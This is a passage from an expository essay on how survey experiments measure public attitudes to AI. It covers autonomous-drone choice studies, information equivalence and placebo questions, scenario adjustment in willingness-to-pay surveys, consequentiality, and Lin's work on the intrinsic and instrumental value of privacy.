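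Horowitz (2016) replied in *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had tested whether opposition depends on context, and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Some of his respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He chose favourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to know whether anything would change their minds. He also criticised her plain question because someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

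Carpenter was right that one-sided scenarios can't show how the public would weigh the advantages against the dangers. But a question without context isn't neutral either, because respondents supply their own. Someone who imagines a robot firing into a crowd will oppose it partly because of a belief about how well it works.

Moral objections can also depend on outcomes. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they feel strongly that armies must not kill civilians may drop that opposition if the weapons turn out to kill fewer. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that the stability of people's attitudes depends on the strength of their moral conviction and on whether it concerns the weapon's inherent characteristics or its outcomes. Carpenter's opponents could therefore have cited moral principles and still been open to evidence about performance.

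### A choice between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka avoided the problem of people who dislike all weapons by offering a choice between two. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, they surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022 about a military operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. Participants chose which drone a commander should use to attack a suspected training camp in a village, one that a human pilot controls remotely or one that chooses its own target.

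Each participant read one of five versions. The first did not mention how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents. Three others stated that, in past operations, this risk had been, respectively, the same for both drones, somewhat higher for the piloted drone, and much higher for the piloted drone. The fifth stated equal risks and added that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings.

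When the researchers did not mention the risk, only 7 percent of participants chose the autonomous drone. The results for the other versions are in *odds ratios*, which compare the odds of an answer between two versions. The odds are the share of people who give the answer divided by the share who don't, so 7 percent corresponds to odds of 7 to 93, or about 0.075. Telling participants that the risks were equal roughly doubled the odds to 0.15, which means that about 13 percent chose the autonomous drone. When the piloted drone was somewhat riskier, the odds were ten times as high as when the risks were equal, which implies that about 61 percent chose the autonomous drone. When the piloted drone was much riskier, about 66 percent did, but the difference between these last two groups was not statistically significant.

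These results make it hard to say why people were so reluctant to choose the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 300 people by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, respondents put the risk of hitting the wrong target at around 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Most people who chose the piloted drone without information about the risks also gave similar reasons, such as that a human could better recognise civilians. The researchers suggest that such beliefs may be one of the main causes of the aversion. Yet when they told participants that the risks were equal, support for the autonomous drone rose only from 7 to about 13 percent.

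Perhaps many participants did not believe that the risks were equal, which is a problem for every experiment of this kind. Or perhaps they mildly preferred a human pilot, and accuracy was the easiest reason to give. A mild preference would fit the pattern well, because it would decide nearly every choice between equally accurate drones, but a modest difference in civilian deaths would outweigh it.

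Promising that officers would be held accountable did not increase support for the autonomous drone. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths from an autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. People may care about accountability without basing their choice of weapon on it. Those given the promise may also have doubted that an army would punish its officers, in which case the promise would not have changed their expectations.

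The researchers measured concern for human dignity differently, since no technical improvement could remove it. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants returned to rate whether terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution system would violate prisoners' dignity. Those more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But the item about only humans killing humans is close to a question about which drone they prefer, so some of this link comes from the overlap between the two questions.

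Even people who were concerned about dignity tended to set that concern aside when the piloted drone was riskier for civilians. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. Many people apparently object to automated killing without thinking that it insults the victim's dignity.

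The choice of Boko Haram may have made people more willing to accept an autonomous attack than they would be in a war between states. *Mind over Metal*, an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, tested this by varying the targeting risk and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to a February 2026 summary by the peace research centre PRC Prague, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. These results make it less likely that the American findings depended on the terrorist target or on something peculiar to Americans. Jungherr and colleagues, by contrast, measured only principled opposition in their nine countries,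 not opposition that depends on outcomes.

### How much of the opposition is about performance

The experiments differ widely in how much opposition disappeared when researchers described a better AI, as the table shows. For jobs, opposition means that an occupation lacked majority support for automation, and for drones, it means that a person chose the piloted one. The later drone figures are estimates from the odds ratios.

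| Study | What respondents read about the AI | Opposition before | Opposition after | Share of opposition that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friis and Riley | Better than humans and much cheaper | 70% of occupations | 42% of occupations | 40% |
| Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka | Same risk to civilians as a piloted drone | 93% of people | 87% of people | 7% |
| Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka | Somewhat lower risk | 93% of people | 39% of people | 58% |
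| Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka | Much lower risk | 93% of people | 34% of people | 63% |

In the drone experiment, 93 percent of the opposition to the autonomous drone remained when the risks were equal, but most of it disappeared when the autonomous drone was safer. A campaigner against autonomous weapons could cite the first result to argue that the opposition is principled, while an arms manufacturer could cite the second to argue that it is mostly about performance. The manufacturer is closer to the truth under the usual definition, but that definition doesn't reflect most people's preference for a human when choosing one led to no extra deaths.

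Surveys differ on whether opponents of AI say that evidence would change their minds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of four uses of AI, in which most participants had no objection. Most of those who did object said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. By contrast, in the Future of Life Institute's poll, most of those who objected to expert-level AI said they would accept it if it were proven safe. People may find it easier to accept a condition that a pollster offers them than to admit that they might be wrong. They may also be poor judges of what would change their minds, in which case an experiment that describes a better system is more informative than asking them how they would react to one.

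Researchers could learn more by measuring how much better than humans an AI must perform before each person accepts it. Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered a plan for such an experiment in May, under the title *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*. About 1,500 Americans were to consider either AI weapons or AI judges, with or without a human who could override each decision. They would first choose between humans and an AI that achieves the same results. The AI's results would then improve in steps, from 1 percent better than the humans' to 100 percent better, until the participant accepted the AI or had refused every offer.

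Participants would do this separately for performance, equal treatment and cost, which avoids the combined change in Friis and Riley's question. The design would also identify people like Dina, who refuse an AI that is only as good as a human but accept one that is sufficiently better. The step at which they switch would show roughly how much better the AI must be to outweigh their objection.

The plan raises the concern about demand effects again, because each participant answers a long series of questions in which only a number changes. As a partial check, Chan and Kurtis set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in weapons or courts, and let participants raise or lower the amount. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen decision. Changing the donation meant giving up part of a possible bonus, so a participant who only wanted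 to please the researchers would have to risk some money to do it.

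## Do respondents accept the capability they are told about?

Researchers can tell respondents how well an AI system works, but respondents may not believe them. This may have happened when Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka described two drones as equally risky. Respondents may also believe what they read and infer things the researchers never mentioned.

### When Ben half believes the figure

Ben, who counts an error as 100 lost minutes, expected the AI assistant to raise errors by 2 percentage points. The company tells its staff that errors will rise by 0.5 points. If Ben believed this, he would answer "yes". But he suspects that the company tested the assistant on easy tasks, so he takes the midpoint of the two figures, 1.25 points. His total is then 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 minutes per task, so he still answers "no".

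Suppose the company knows that Ben minds errors as much as Ana does, and assumes that he believed its figure. It finds that he would accept the assistant only if it saved more than 1.25 minutes per task. The added errors should account for 0.5 of those minutes, so the company attributes the other 0.75 to a principled objection like Dina's. But Ben has no such objection, and better evidence would persuade him to accept the assistant.

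Asking about several error rates doesn't solve the problem. If the company describes an assistant that adds no errors, Ben again moves only halfway from his own estimate to the company's. He expects a rise of 1 point, so he needs a saving of one minute. Cutting the stated rise by 0.5 points has cut his switching point by only 0.25 minutes, so the company calculates that he counts an error as 50 lost minutes, half the true figure. It also concludes that he wants the remaining minute as a matter of principle, since an assistant that adds no errors seems to leave him nothing else to object to.

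People who start out expecting less of AI will look more principled. A colleague who expected errors to rise by 5 points would settle at 2.75 points, and the company's first calculation would count 2.25 minutes as her principled objection. The same could have happened in Friis and Riley's survey, where people who expect little of AI had to imagine an AI that outperforms humans.

The company can check whether Ben accepts its figure by asking him, once he has read it, how many more errors he expects. If he says 12.5 per 1,000 tasks, his switching point of 1.25 minutes implies that he loses 100 minutes to each error, which is correct. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) includes a question of this kind. Participants moved a slider to show how often they thought an AI assistant had correctly judged whether a person was under or over 21.

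*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment in which an AI gave advice on spotting lies, asked participants about the AI's ability at the end, because people who state a belief first may then act to match it. But people asked at the end may adjust their stated belief to justify choices they have already made. Researchers can randomise whether the question comes before or after the choices to see if the order makes a difference.

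Even when a survey gives precise figures, people's answers can depend on other beliefs. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) asked people in the UK to trade accuracy for speed in an AI system that decides welfare claims. On average, they would accept a 5-point loss of accuracy to get a decision a week sooner. But people who trusted the government less were much less willing to accept the AI, whether or not they claimed welfare themselves. They may have doubted the accuracy figure, or believed it but assumed that nobody in government would correct the mistakes.

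### How one stated fact changes other beliefs

Respondents' background beliefs, such as the assumption about uncorrected mistakes, can differ between versions of a question. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) formally defines information equivalence, the condition that rules out such differences.

Suppose researchers describe an AI system as private to half of their respondents, chosen at random. Let *Z* be the version a respondent reads (1 if it describes the system as private, 0 if it doesn't), *D* their belief about whether the system is private, *B* their background beliefs and *Y* their answer. The researchers want to know *Y*(*D* = 1) − *Y*(*D* = 0), the change in the answer when only the belief about privacy changes. Information equivalence requires that

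*B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0) for every respondent.

Random assignment can't guarantee that each person would have the same background beliefs whichever version they read. It makes the two groups alike before they read the text, but the two versions can then change those beliefs in different ways.

Economists call a similar condition the *exclusion restriction*. For example, they can use a school's admission lottery to study how attending the school affects earnings only if winning the lottery affects earnings solely through attendance. In a survey, researchers can randomly assign a text but not a belief, so the text has to affect answers solely through the belief they are studying.

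If the restriction holds, researchers who measure the belief can correct for people who ignored the text. Suppose the word "private" raises support by 6 points overall and convinces 60 percent of respondents, while nobody draws the opposite conclusion. The belief then raised support by an average of 10 points (6 divided by 0.6) among the respondents convinced by the word.

If the restriction fails, the result may have the wrong sign. For example, a patient who values privacy may reject a private AI system because she assumes it is less accurate. A researcher who doesn't know this would conclude that she dislikes privacy. Economists who ask what people would pay for a described change have a related problem, which they call scenario adjustment.

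Dafoe and colleagues predict which background beliefs will change with a "realistic Bayesian" model, which assumes that respondents know roughly which features go together in the real world and update their beliefs according to the laws of probability. Democracies are more common in Europe than elsewhere, so someone who reads that a country is a democracy should think it more likely to be European. The model predicts that respondents will also change their beliefs about the other features that make it hard to compare real democracies with real dictatorships.

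Respondents probably know less about which features of AI go together, so their inferences may be harder to predict. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) proposes a model in which people judge how difficult a task is for AI by how difficult it is for humans. Under this model, someone who reads that an AI succeeded at a task should raise their opinion of it more if the task was hard than if it was easy. A pollster who mentions that an AI can solve research problems in mathematics may therefore lead respondents to assume that it can also book a train ticket, even though the first ability doesn't imply the second.

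*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested whether an AI that often refuses to answer seems more or less accurate when it does answer, and found no difference on average. But information equivalence has to hold for each respondent, and the average could hide opposite reactions. Some participants may have taken the refusals as a sign of care and others as a sign of ignorance.

### Calling a country a democracy

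In July 2015, Dafoe and colleagues tested their model with 3,080 Americans. Everyone read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it was not. Everyone then said whether they would support using military force against it. Political scientists use this scenario to find out whether people are less willing to attack democracies.

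The researchers then asked *placebo questions*, about things that the feature they were varying could not have caused. If the two groups answer these differently, respondents have inferred something from the text that the researchers did not intend. The ten questions covered the country's region, wealth, main religion, racial majority, oil reserves and military spending, and its alliance, trade, investments and joint military exercises with the United States. Respondents described these as they were ten years earlier, so that few would see them as results of the country's present form of government.

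The two groups gave different answers to all ten questions. People who had read that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States, and less likely to think it had a lot of oil. If they were then less willing to attack it, that might have been because they thought it was an ally or a Christian country.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, *abstract encouragement*, they told respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country in the news. This made practically no difference.

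They also tried giving respondents more details, which they call *covariate control*. Some respondents read about the country's military strength and its trade and alliances with the United States. The groups' beliefs about trade and alliances became more similar, as did their beliefs about the closely related topics of investments and joint exercises. But the differences almost never disappeared, and the groups still disagreed widely about region, wealth, religion, race and oil.

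The most successful remedy was an *embedded natural experiment*, a scenario in which chance decides the feature. All respondents read that the country had been a fragile democracy with a popular president, and that an army officer had shot him two years earlier. In one version, the bullet hit the president's shoulder and democracy survived. In the other, it hit his head and the army took power. Where a bullet lands has nothing to do with a country's oil or religion, so respondents had little reason to infer anything about either from the outcome. The groups' beliefs were much closer on most of the ten questions, including those on trade and alliances, which the detailed version had addressed directly.

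All three scenarios still led to the same conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a country they believe to be a democracy. The estimated effect was somewhat larger when chance decided. So a failure of information equivalence doesn't always ruin a result, but researchers have to check to know whether it has. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed experiments of this type in political science and found signs that the researchers were aware of the problem in only 14 percent of them.

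### Where the remedies fall short

Using chance in a scenario doesn't always work as well as it did with the president. Dafoe and colleagues, working with the political scientist Audrey Latura, studied whether people are more likely to accept a time-consuming promotion if their employer subsidises childcare. Simply telling respondents that the company did so also changed their other beliefs about it. In another version, everyone read that the company ran a free day-care centre and gave out places by lottery, and half read that they had won a place. The two groups' beliefs about the company were more similar in this version, but they still differed.

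The researchers suspect that this happened because they had not stated the odds, so people could treat the result of a fair lottery as a clue about the employer. Someone who lost could assume that the company offered only a few places, for publicity, while someone who won could assume that it offered many.

Scenarios that depend on chance have other limits. It is hard to think of a believable accident that would turn a country like Belgium into a dictatorship, so the result from the scenario in which a president is shot may apply only to countries where a coup is likely. The accident can also affect respondents' answers directly. A president who survives a shooting may win their sympathy, which could make them less willing to attack. To check this, Dafoe and colleagues wrote another version in which the victim was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and found a similar effect.

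Adding details makes respondents tired of reading. The combination of details may also become unbelievable, like a Western European democracy that uses sharia law in criminal trials. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) question whether the tradeoff between context and control is as simple as experimenters often assume.

Some details make the problem worse. If researchers state that the country is in the Middle East, the word "democracy" becomes a stronger clue about its religion, because democracy and a Muslim majority go together even less often there than elsewhere. In a survey about AI, respondents who are told that a private system and an ordinary one are equally accurate might assume that the private one costs more. A researcher could also remove the thing that respondents value, for example by stating that the two systems leak patient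 data equally often.

Researchers could name a real product instead of describing an imaginary one, since a name brings many details to mind. In another experiment, Dafoe and colleagues found that naming Iran reduced the differences in background beliefs but did not eliminate them. They expect names to help less when respondents know little about the thing named. Most people would know little about how one AI model differs from another.

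### A lottery for private scans

Suppose a hospital wants to know how much its patients care about the privacy of their scans. It plans to describe an AI system that looks for tumours, telling half the patients that scans stay on the hospital's computers and the other half that scans go to the company that built the system. The first group might assume that the system learns from fewer cases and is less accurate.

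According to Dafoe and colleagues, a good placebo question is about something that the text may lead people to infer, that could affect their answer, and that the feature could not really have changed. The hospital could ask:

- In tests last year, before the hospital decided where to keep the scans, how many tumours do you think the system missed out of every 100?
- How long do you think it took to read a scan in those tests?
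- How many other hospitals do you think were already using the system at that time?

The hospital should not use a question about the system's current price as a placebo, because storing scans on its own computers could make the system more expensive.

If the two groups answered the first question differently, the hospital could switch to a scenario like this one:

*Your hospital uses an AI system to look for tumours. The same system reads every scan. The hospital has room to keep half of this year's scans on its own computers, and sends the other half to the company that built the system. A random draw decides which scans stay. Yours will [stay in the hospital / go to the company]. Would you let the AI read your scan today, or wait two weeks for a doctor to read it?*

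The scenario states the odds, which avoids the problem with the childcare lottery, and it gives patients no reason to think the system is more accurate for one group than for the other. A hospital that leaves privacy to chance may seem careless, but it should seem equally careless to both groups. The result would apply only to where this hospital keeps its scans, and we could infer little from it about privacy in a chatbot.

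Safety is harder to separate from other features. Respondents may assume that a "safe" assistant is slow because it checks its work, or that it refuses more requests. These assumptions distort the answer if the company wants to know how much people value safety itself. But safety checks may really slow the assistant down, and then respondents who expect a slow assistant are judging the actual product. If the company wants to know whether people would use the safe version, it should let respondents assume it is slow or tell them its true speed.

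### Safeguards that people may already assume

Assumptions that respondents bring to a survey can also make a feature look worthless. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers about whether AI could ever have experiences such as pleasure and pain. In one experiment, respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had such experiences. They then said how strongly they supported or opposed the project.

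One group read nothing else. A second read that there were no safeguards to make negative or painful experiences less likely, and a third read that there were. The table shows how many people opposed the project.

| | Safeguards not mentioned | No safeguards | Safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 34% | 60% | 30% |
| AI researchers | 20% | 56% | 18% |

Stating that there were no safeguards lowered average support by about 0.90 points on a five-point scale, compared with not mentioning safeguards. Stating that there were safeguards made no statistically significant difference.

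The simplest explanation is that most people had already assumed the company would take precautions, so they learned something new only when they read that it hadn't. Opposition among the public was slightly lower when people were told of safeguards than when safeguards weren't mentioned. This may be because a few people had not assumed there would be any, or it may be chance.

Respondents may also have doubted that the safeguards would work, but doubt can't easily explain the whole pattern. If they had assumed from the start that the AI had no effective protection, they would have learned little from reading that it had none, and their support should not have fallen so far.

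Respondents may have concluded that a company that does nothing to prevent suffering in its own AI is reckless in general, and worried about what it would do to people. If so, they care less about AI suffering than the drop in support suggests.

The wording may also have affected the answers. Both texts about safeguards mentioned painful experiences, which people in the first group may never have thought about. The mention of pain could have lowered support, and the promise of safeguards could have raised it again by about the same amount. This explanation fits the results as well as the first one, even if nobody assumed there were safeguards.

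Researchers could test this by adding a fourth group that reads that the AI might have painful experiences but reads nothing about safeguards. If support in this group were as high as in the first, the mention of pain would not be the cause. Researchers could also ask people in the first group whether they had assumed the company had safeguards.

Estimates of how much the public values safeguards depend heavily on the comparison used. A pollster who compared "safeguards in place" with no mention of safeguards would conclude that people hardly care about them, while one who compared it with "no safeguards" would find a difference of about one point on a five-point scale. The two pollsters could get these different results even if their respondents weighted values identically.

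### Features that a choice experiment leaves out

Respondents may also ignore what a question leaves out instead of making assumptions about it. Fu and Li (2025) argue in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* that this makes features look more important in choice experiments than they are in real life. Their model is also a weighted sum, but each feature's weight depends on how much it stands out. The weights sum to one, so a feature gets more weight when there are fewer others to consider.

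For example, a patient in an experiment who compares two AI systems by privacy and price alone might give each feature a weight of 0.5. In a real hospital, she would also consider the waiting time, the journey and her doctor's advice, and the weight on privacy might fall to 0.1. The same improvement in privacy would then matter five times as much in the experiment as in the hospital.

Features can also switch places in order of importance, or seem to have the opposite effect. Suppose one system is both less private and much more expensive than another. If its privacy improves to match the other's, the patient may stop noticing privacy and think only about price, which could make her less likely to choose the improved system.

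Fu and Li found support for their predictions in data from earlier choice experiments and from new ones of their own. Choice experiments can still match real behaviour well, as Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto found earlier. Fu and Li think the match was close in that case largely because respondents saw nearly all the features that people had considered in the real decisions.

Carroll and colleagues' experiment left out accuracy. Participants who ignored accuracy would seem to care more about privacy than they did, and those who assumed that private systems were less accurate would seem to care less. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by telling participants that both systems are equally accurate. The preference for privacy should shrink if people had ignored accuracy, and grow if they had assumed that privacy reduced it.

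Political scientists use a design like this to estimate a *controlled direct effect*, which is the effect of one feature when researchers hold another fixed. Some respondents read only whether the AI system is private, and others also read that it is 95 percent accurate. Suppose the results look like this:

| Share who accept the system | Accuracy not stated | Accuracy stated as 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
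| Ordinary system | 50% | 60% |
| Private system | 55% | 75% |
| Effect of privacy | 5 points | 15 points |

The controlled direct effect of privacy, measured when respondents are told the system's accuracy, is 15 points, three times the effect when they have to guess it. Respondents who had to guess may have assumed that the private system was less accurate, which would have hidden most of their preference for privacy. Respondents may also care more about privacy once they know that a system works well. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, though placebo questions would help.

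In an experiment about US Supreme Court nominees, Democrats who did not know a nominee's party were more likely to support a Black nominee than a white one. Stating the party reduced this effect, probably because many had assumed the Black nominees were Democrats.

The design also depends on whether respondents believe the added information. If the patients, like Ben, only half believe the 95 percent figure, they will still assume the private system is somewhat less accurate. Researchers would then underestimate how much that assumption affected the original answers.

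The added information must not change other background beliefs either. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment in which Americans judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. The original researcher had stated how good a worker each applicant was, so that any remaining difference in how respondents judged them would show racial hostility rather than beliefs about work. When the experiment was repeated, this detail evened out most beliefs about the applicants, but respondents still made different assumptions about who had grown up poor and who was likely to have another child. Those assumptions, as well as hostility, could explain the remaining difference. Similarly, a person who still rejects an AI judge after reading that it is as accurate as a human one may object on principle, or may assume that nobody could appeal its decisions.

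## Asking what people would pay

Contingent valuation surveys ask people how much they would pay for a change. This makes the tradeoff more concrete than asking whether safety matters, but the answers still depend on how much of the promised change people expect to get.

### From a yes or no to a value

Suppose a city uses AI to run its electricity grid and wants to know what households would pay to have independent engineers test the system. Researchers first tell households that the AI has a 3 percent chance of causing a week-long blackout in the next ten years without the tests, and a 2 percent chance with them. They then explain that if the city adopts the programme, every household will pay a single charge on its electricity bill. Finally, each household sees one price, picked at random, and answers yes or no.

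Suppose 80 percent of households say yes at $50, 60 percent at $100, 40 percent at $200 and 10 percent at $400. Because each household was randomly assigned a price, the researchers can treat the four groups as samples of the same population. The median household would therefore pay between $100 and $200. For a cautious estimate of the average, the researchers can assume each household would pay only the highest of these prices that it would accept. That means $50 for 20 percent of households, $100 for another 20 percent, $200 for 30 percent, $400 for 10 percent and nothing for the remaining 20 percent. The average is $130 per household, or $13 million for a city of 100,000 households.

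Suppose a household values a cut of one percentage point at $400 but believes that only a quarter of the promised cut will happen. It will pay no more than $100. An analyst who assumes the household believed the description will conclude that it values a one-point cut at $100, a quarter of the true value. If every household had the same doubts and paid in proportion to the cut it expected, the city's total would have been $52 million had they all fully believed the description. A city that knew the tests worked and could buy them for $20 million would wrongly turn them down if it relied on the survey's total.

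### When people change the scenario

Economists call what this household did *scenario adjustment*. People answer the question but replace some of its details with their own. Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2009), in *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research*, measured how often this happened in a survey about health risks. Americans made 7,520 choices, each time picking one of two programmes or neither. Each programme was meant to lower the risk of one illness through a blood test and any treatment the test showed to be necessary. In one example, respondents read that they might die of a sudden heart attack at 67, and that they could cut the risk from 40 in 1,000 to 36 in 1,000 for $17 a month.

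After each choice, respondents said when they expected the benefits of each programme to start for them. A man whose relatives had heart attacks at 50 might expect to benefit long before 67. The answer matched the date in the description for only 27 percent of the programmes. Respondents expected to benefit earlier from 55 percent of the programmes, later from 10 percent and never from 8 percent.

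Cameron and colleagues then let the weights in their model vary with the gap between the stated date and the date the respondent expected, and calculated what people would have paid without that gap. For a 45-year-old earning $42,000 a year, the value of avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of sudden death in the near future rose from $4.57 to $6.10. For a risk 20 years away, it fell from $2.43 to zero. Some people were apparently willing to pay for protection against a distant illness because they expected to need it sooner. A health agency that ignored this would spend too much on distant risks and too little on immediate ones.

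The 55 percent figure is probably too high, because the question asked when respondents would "begin to value highly" each programme's benefits. Someone might accept that the heart attack would come at 67 and still value the peace of mind from 50 onwards. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that the question may not have been ideal. They also doubt that researchers should always correct for respondents' adjustments. Shoppers may revise sellers' claims in the same way, so a researcher who wants to predict what people will buy may do better not to make the correction.

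Some people refuse to pay because they object to the scenario or the payment, not because they place a low value on the change itself. Such a refusal is called a *protest answer*. In the health survey, respondents who chose neither programme could explain that they couldn't afford one, which is an ordinary economic reason, or that they didn't believe the programmes would work, which means they rejected the scenario. In the city's survey, a household might care a great deal about blackouts but refuse the electricity charge on principle, because it thinks the company that built the AI should pay for the tests.

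Analysts who count protesters as valuing the change at zero will underestimate its value. If they drop protesters, the people who remain trust the programme more and may differ in other ways. The line between protest and adjustment is also rather arbitrary. Suppose two households differ only in how much they doubt the programme. One expects a quarter of the promised cut, says it would pay $100, and stays in the data. The other expects no cut, says it would pay nothing, and may be counted as a protester.

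### Whether the answer affects the decision

Households also have beliefs about the survey itself. If they think the city will ignore the results, they have no financial reason to prefer any answer. If they think the city will use the results but never collect the charge, they can say yes to any price. *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves, 2011) calls a question *consequential* if respondents think their answers may influence a decision they care about.

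Building on earlier work by Carson and Groves, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, set out four conditions that together make an honest answer the best one for the respondent:

- Respondents care about the outcome.
- The authorities can make them pay.
- The question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project.
- A yes never makes the project less likely, and at least sometimes makes it more likely.

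Let *v* be the most a household would pay for the programme, *c* the price it sees, and *Δp* the amount by which its yes raises the chance that the city adopts the programme. Saying yes instead of no then changes the household's expected gain by

*Δp* × (*v* − *c*).

Suppose *v* is $400, *c* is $300 and a yes raises the chance by one in 10,000. The household gains one cent on average by saying yes. At a price of $500, it would lose one cent. The household therefore does best to answer honestly as long as its answer has some influence, however small. But doubt still affects an honest answer. If the household expects only a quarter of the cut, its *v* is $100, and it will honestly refuse to pay $300.

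Vossler and colleagues tested the theory with 220 volunteers in Quebec. Each voted on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of C$10 to C$75. In three of the four groups, the votes could lead to a real planting, which participants would pay for out of cash they had received on arrival. In one of these groups, a dice roll picked one of the 12 proposals, which then went ahead with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. The fourth group voted on the same proposals but paid nothing. Participants in all four groups knew that policymakers would see the results.

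The three paying groups valued the trees about equally. For a 600-metre planting of three rows beside a road, the estimated average value was C$45.05 in the dice group and C$59.63 in the group that paid nothing. After voting, participants rated how much they thought public authorities would take their choices into account. Values among non-paying participants who expected more than a weak influence did not differ significantly from those of the paying groups.

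This is encouraging, but only 30 of the 55 people in the non-paying group expected that much influence, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also didn't assign the belief at random, so people who expect the authorities to listen may differ in other ways from people who don't. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for hotly debated topics on which people have entrenched political views or distrust policymakers' aims. AI regulation may well be such a topic.

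Carson and Groves find it implausible that anyone would pay for a survey and then ignore it. Many respondents are less confident that their answers will be used. In a Quebec study, 100 of the 220 participants thought the authorities would take their choices into account only weakly or not at all.

### Are the numbers usable?

Governments use these values to decide which projects are worth their cost, and courts accept them as evidence of environmental damage, such as from an oil spill. Critics argue that many of the numbers are meaningless, partly because people often offer about the same amount for a large change as for a small one. Economists call this *insensitivity to scope*. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds dying in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000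 and $88 to save 200,000.

Perhaps people were expressing support for a good cause and would have named a similar sum for any number of birds. But they also read that the deaths made up much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent or about 2 percent of the bird population, so all three numbers may have seemed small.

Disbelief can have the same effect. Suppose the household that values a one-point cut at $400 thinks safety tests achieve only a quarter-point cut, whatever their promoters promise. It will pay $100 whether the programme promises one point or two. An analyst who doesn't know that the household disbelieves both promises might conclude that it doesn't care how large the cut is.

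The volunteers in Quebec did respond to the length of the planting. Those in the dice group would pay about C$4 more for every extra 100 metres of trees. But each of them voted on plantings of several lengths, which made the differences easy to notice, while each person in the bird survey saw only one number.

Critics also point to *hypothetical bias*, the finding in laboratory experiments that people say they would pay more than they do when the payment is real. Carson and Groves reply that most of these experiments compare real payments with questions that participants know will have no consequences, and that such tests are "completely useless" for judging questions that do have consequences. They cite a large review in which survey values correlated strongly with values economists had inferred from people's behaviour, and were slightly lower on average.

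They accept that surveys overstate voluntary donations and purchases of new products. Saying yes makes it more likely that someone will offer the product but doesn't commit the respondent to buying it. By the same logic, a company that asks customers whether they would buy a safer chatbot will probably overestimate demand, though overestimation is less of a concern for a city that asks about a compulsory charge.

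In 1993, a US government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages. That seems reasonable for a row of trees, because people can picture the trees and expect the authorities to be able to plant them. It is harder to defend for AI safety, because few people can judge whether a test or a rule would work, and they may name a low price only because they doubt that it would.

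### Two reasons to keep data private

A person may want privacy for its own sake, or because they expect someone to use the information against them. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, calls the first motive *intrinsic* and the second *instrumental*. The instrumental motive depends on a belief about what a company will do with the data, so it can change when the company changes its methods. In Lin's model, someone shares a piece of data if

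*payment > intrinsic value + expected loss from what the data reveal*.

To separate the two values, Lin ran a two-stage experiment. Participants first took an ordinary market research survey about smartwatches, which included questions about their income, children, age and plans to buy digital devices. Lin then unexpectedly asked them to share their answers with a fictitious smartwatch manufacturer. They could choose which answers to share, and each one they shared raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point. Because Lin already had the answers from the first stage, she knew even the ones that people refused to share.

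For half of those offered a gift card, the reward was the same whatever their data revealed, so they had no stated financial reason to hide anything. Their choices measured the intrinsic value. For the other half, the chance of winning rose if their data showed a high income or a plan to buy a device, and fell if the data showed the opposite. Any difference between the two groups should come from the instrumental motive. Lin also varied the value of the gift card, which let her express both motives in dollars.

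On average, participants wanted $0.14 to give up privacy about their gender, $1.87 for their income and $2.37 for information about their children. The amounts varied widely between people. To get 97.5 percent of participants to reveal their purchase plans, a company would have to pay each of them $5.08, almost three times the average of $1.83.

People planning to buy a device were more willing to share their plans when doing so raised their reward, and people with no such plans were less willing. Wealthier people had more to gain by revealing their income, but they also cared more about keeping it private for its own sake. A company that assumed people hide only unfavorable information would therefore misjudge those who refused to state their income.

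Lin concludes that participants' beliefs about the reward were accurate on average. The true difference was two percentage points for each step up in income or purchase plans, and she estimates that participants acted as if it were 2.12 points for income and 1.94 for purchase plans. But the ranges around these estimates are wide, from about 0.1 to 4.0 for income and about 0.4 to 3.8 for purchase plans. Participants might have nearly ignored the income rule or thought it was twice as generous as it was, so the data are only weak evidence that they understood it.

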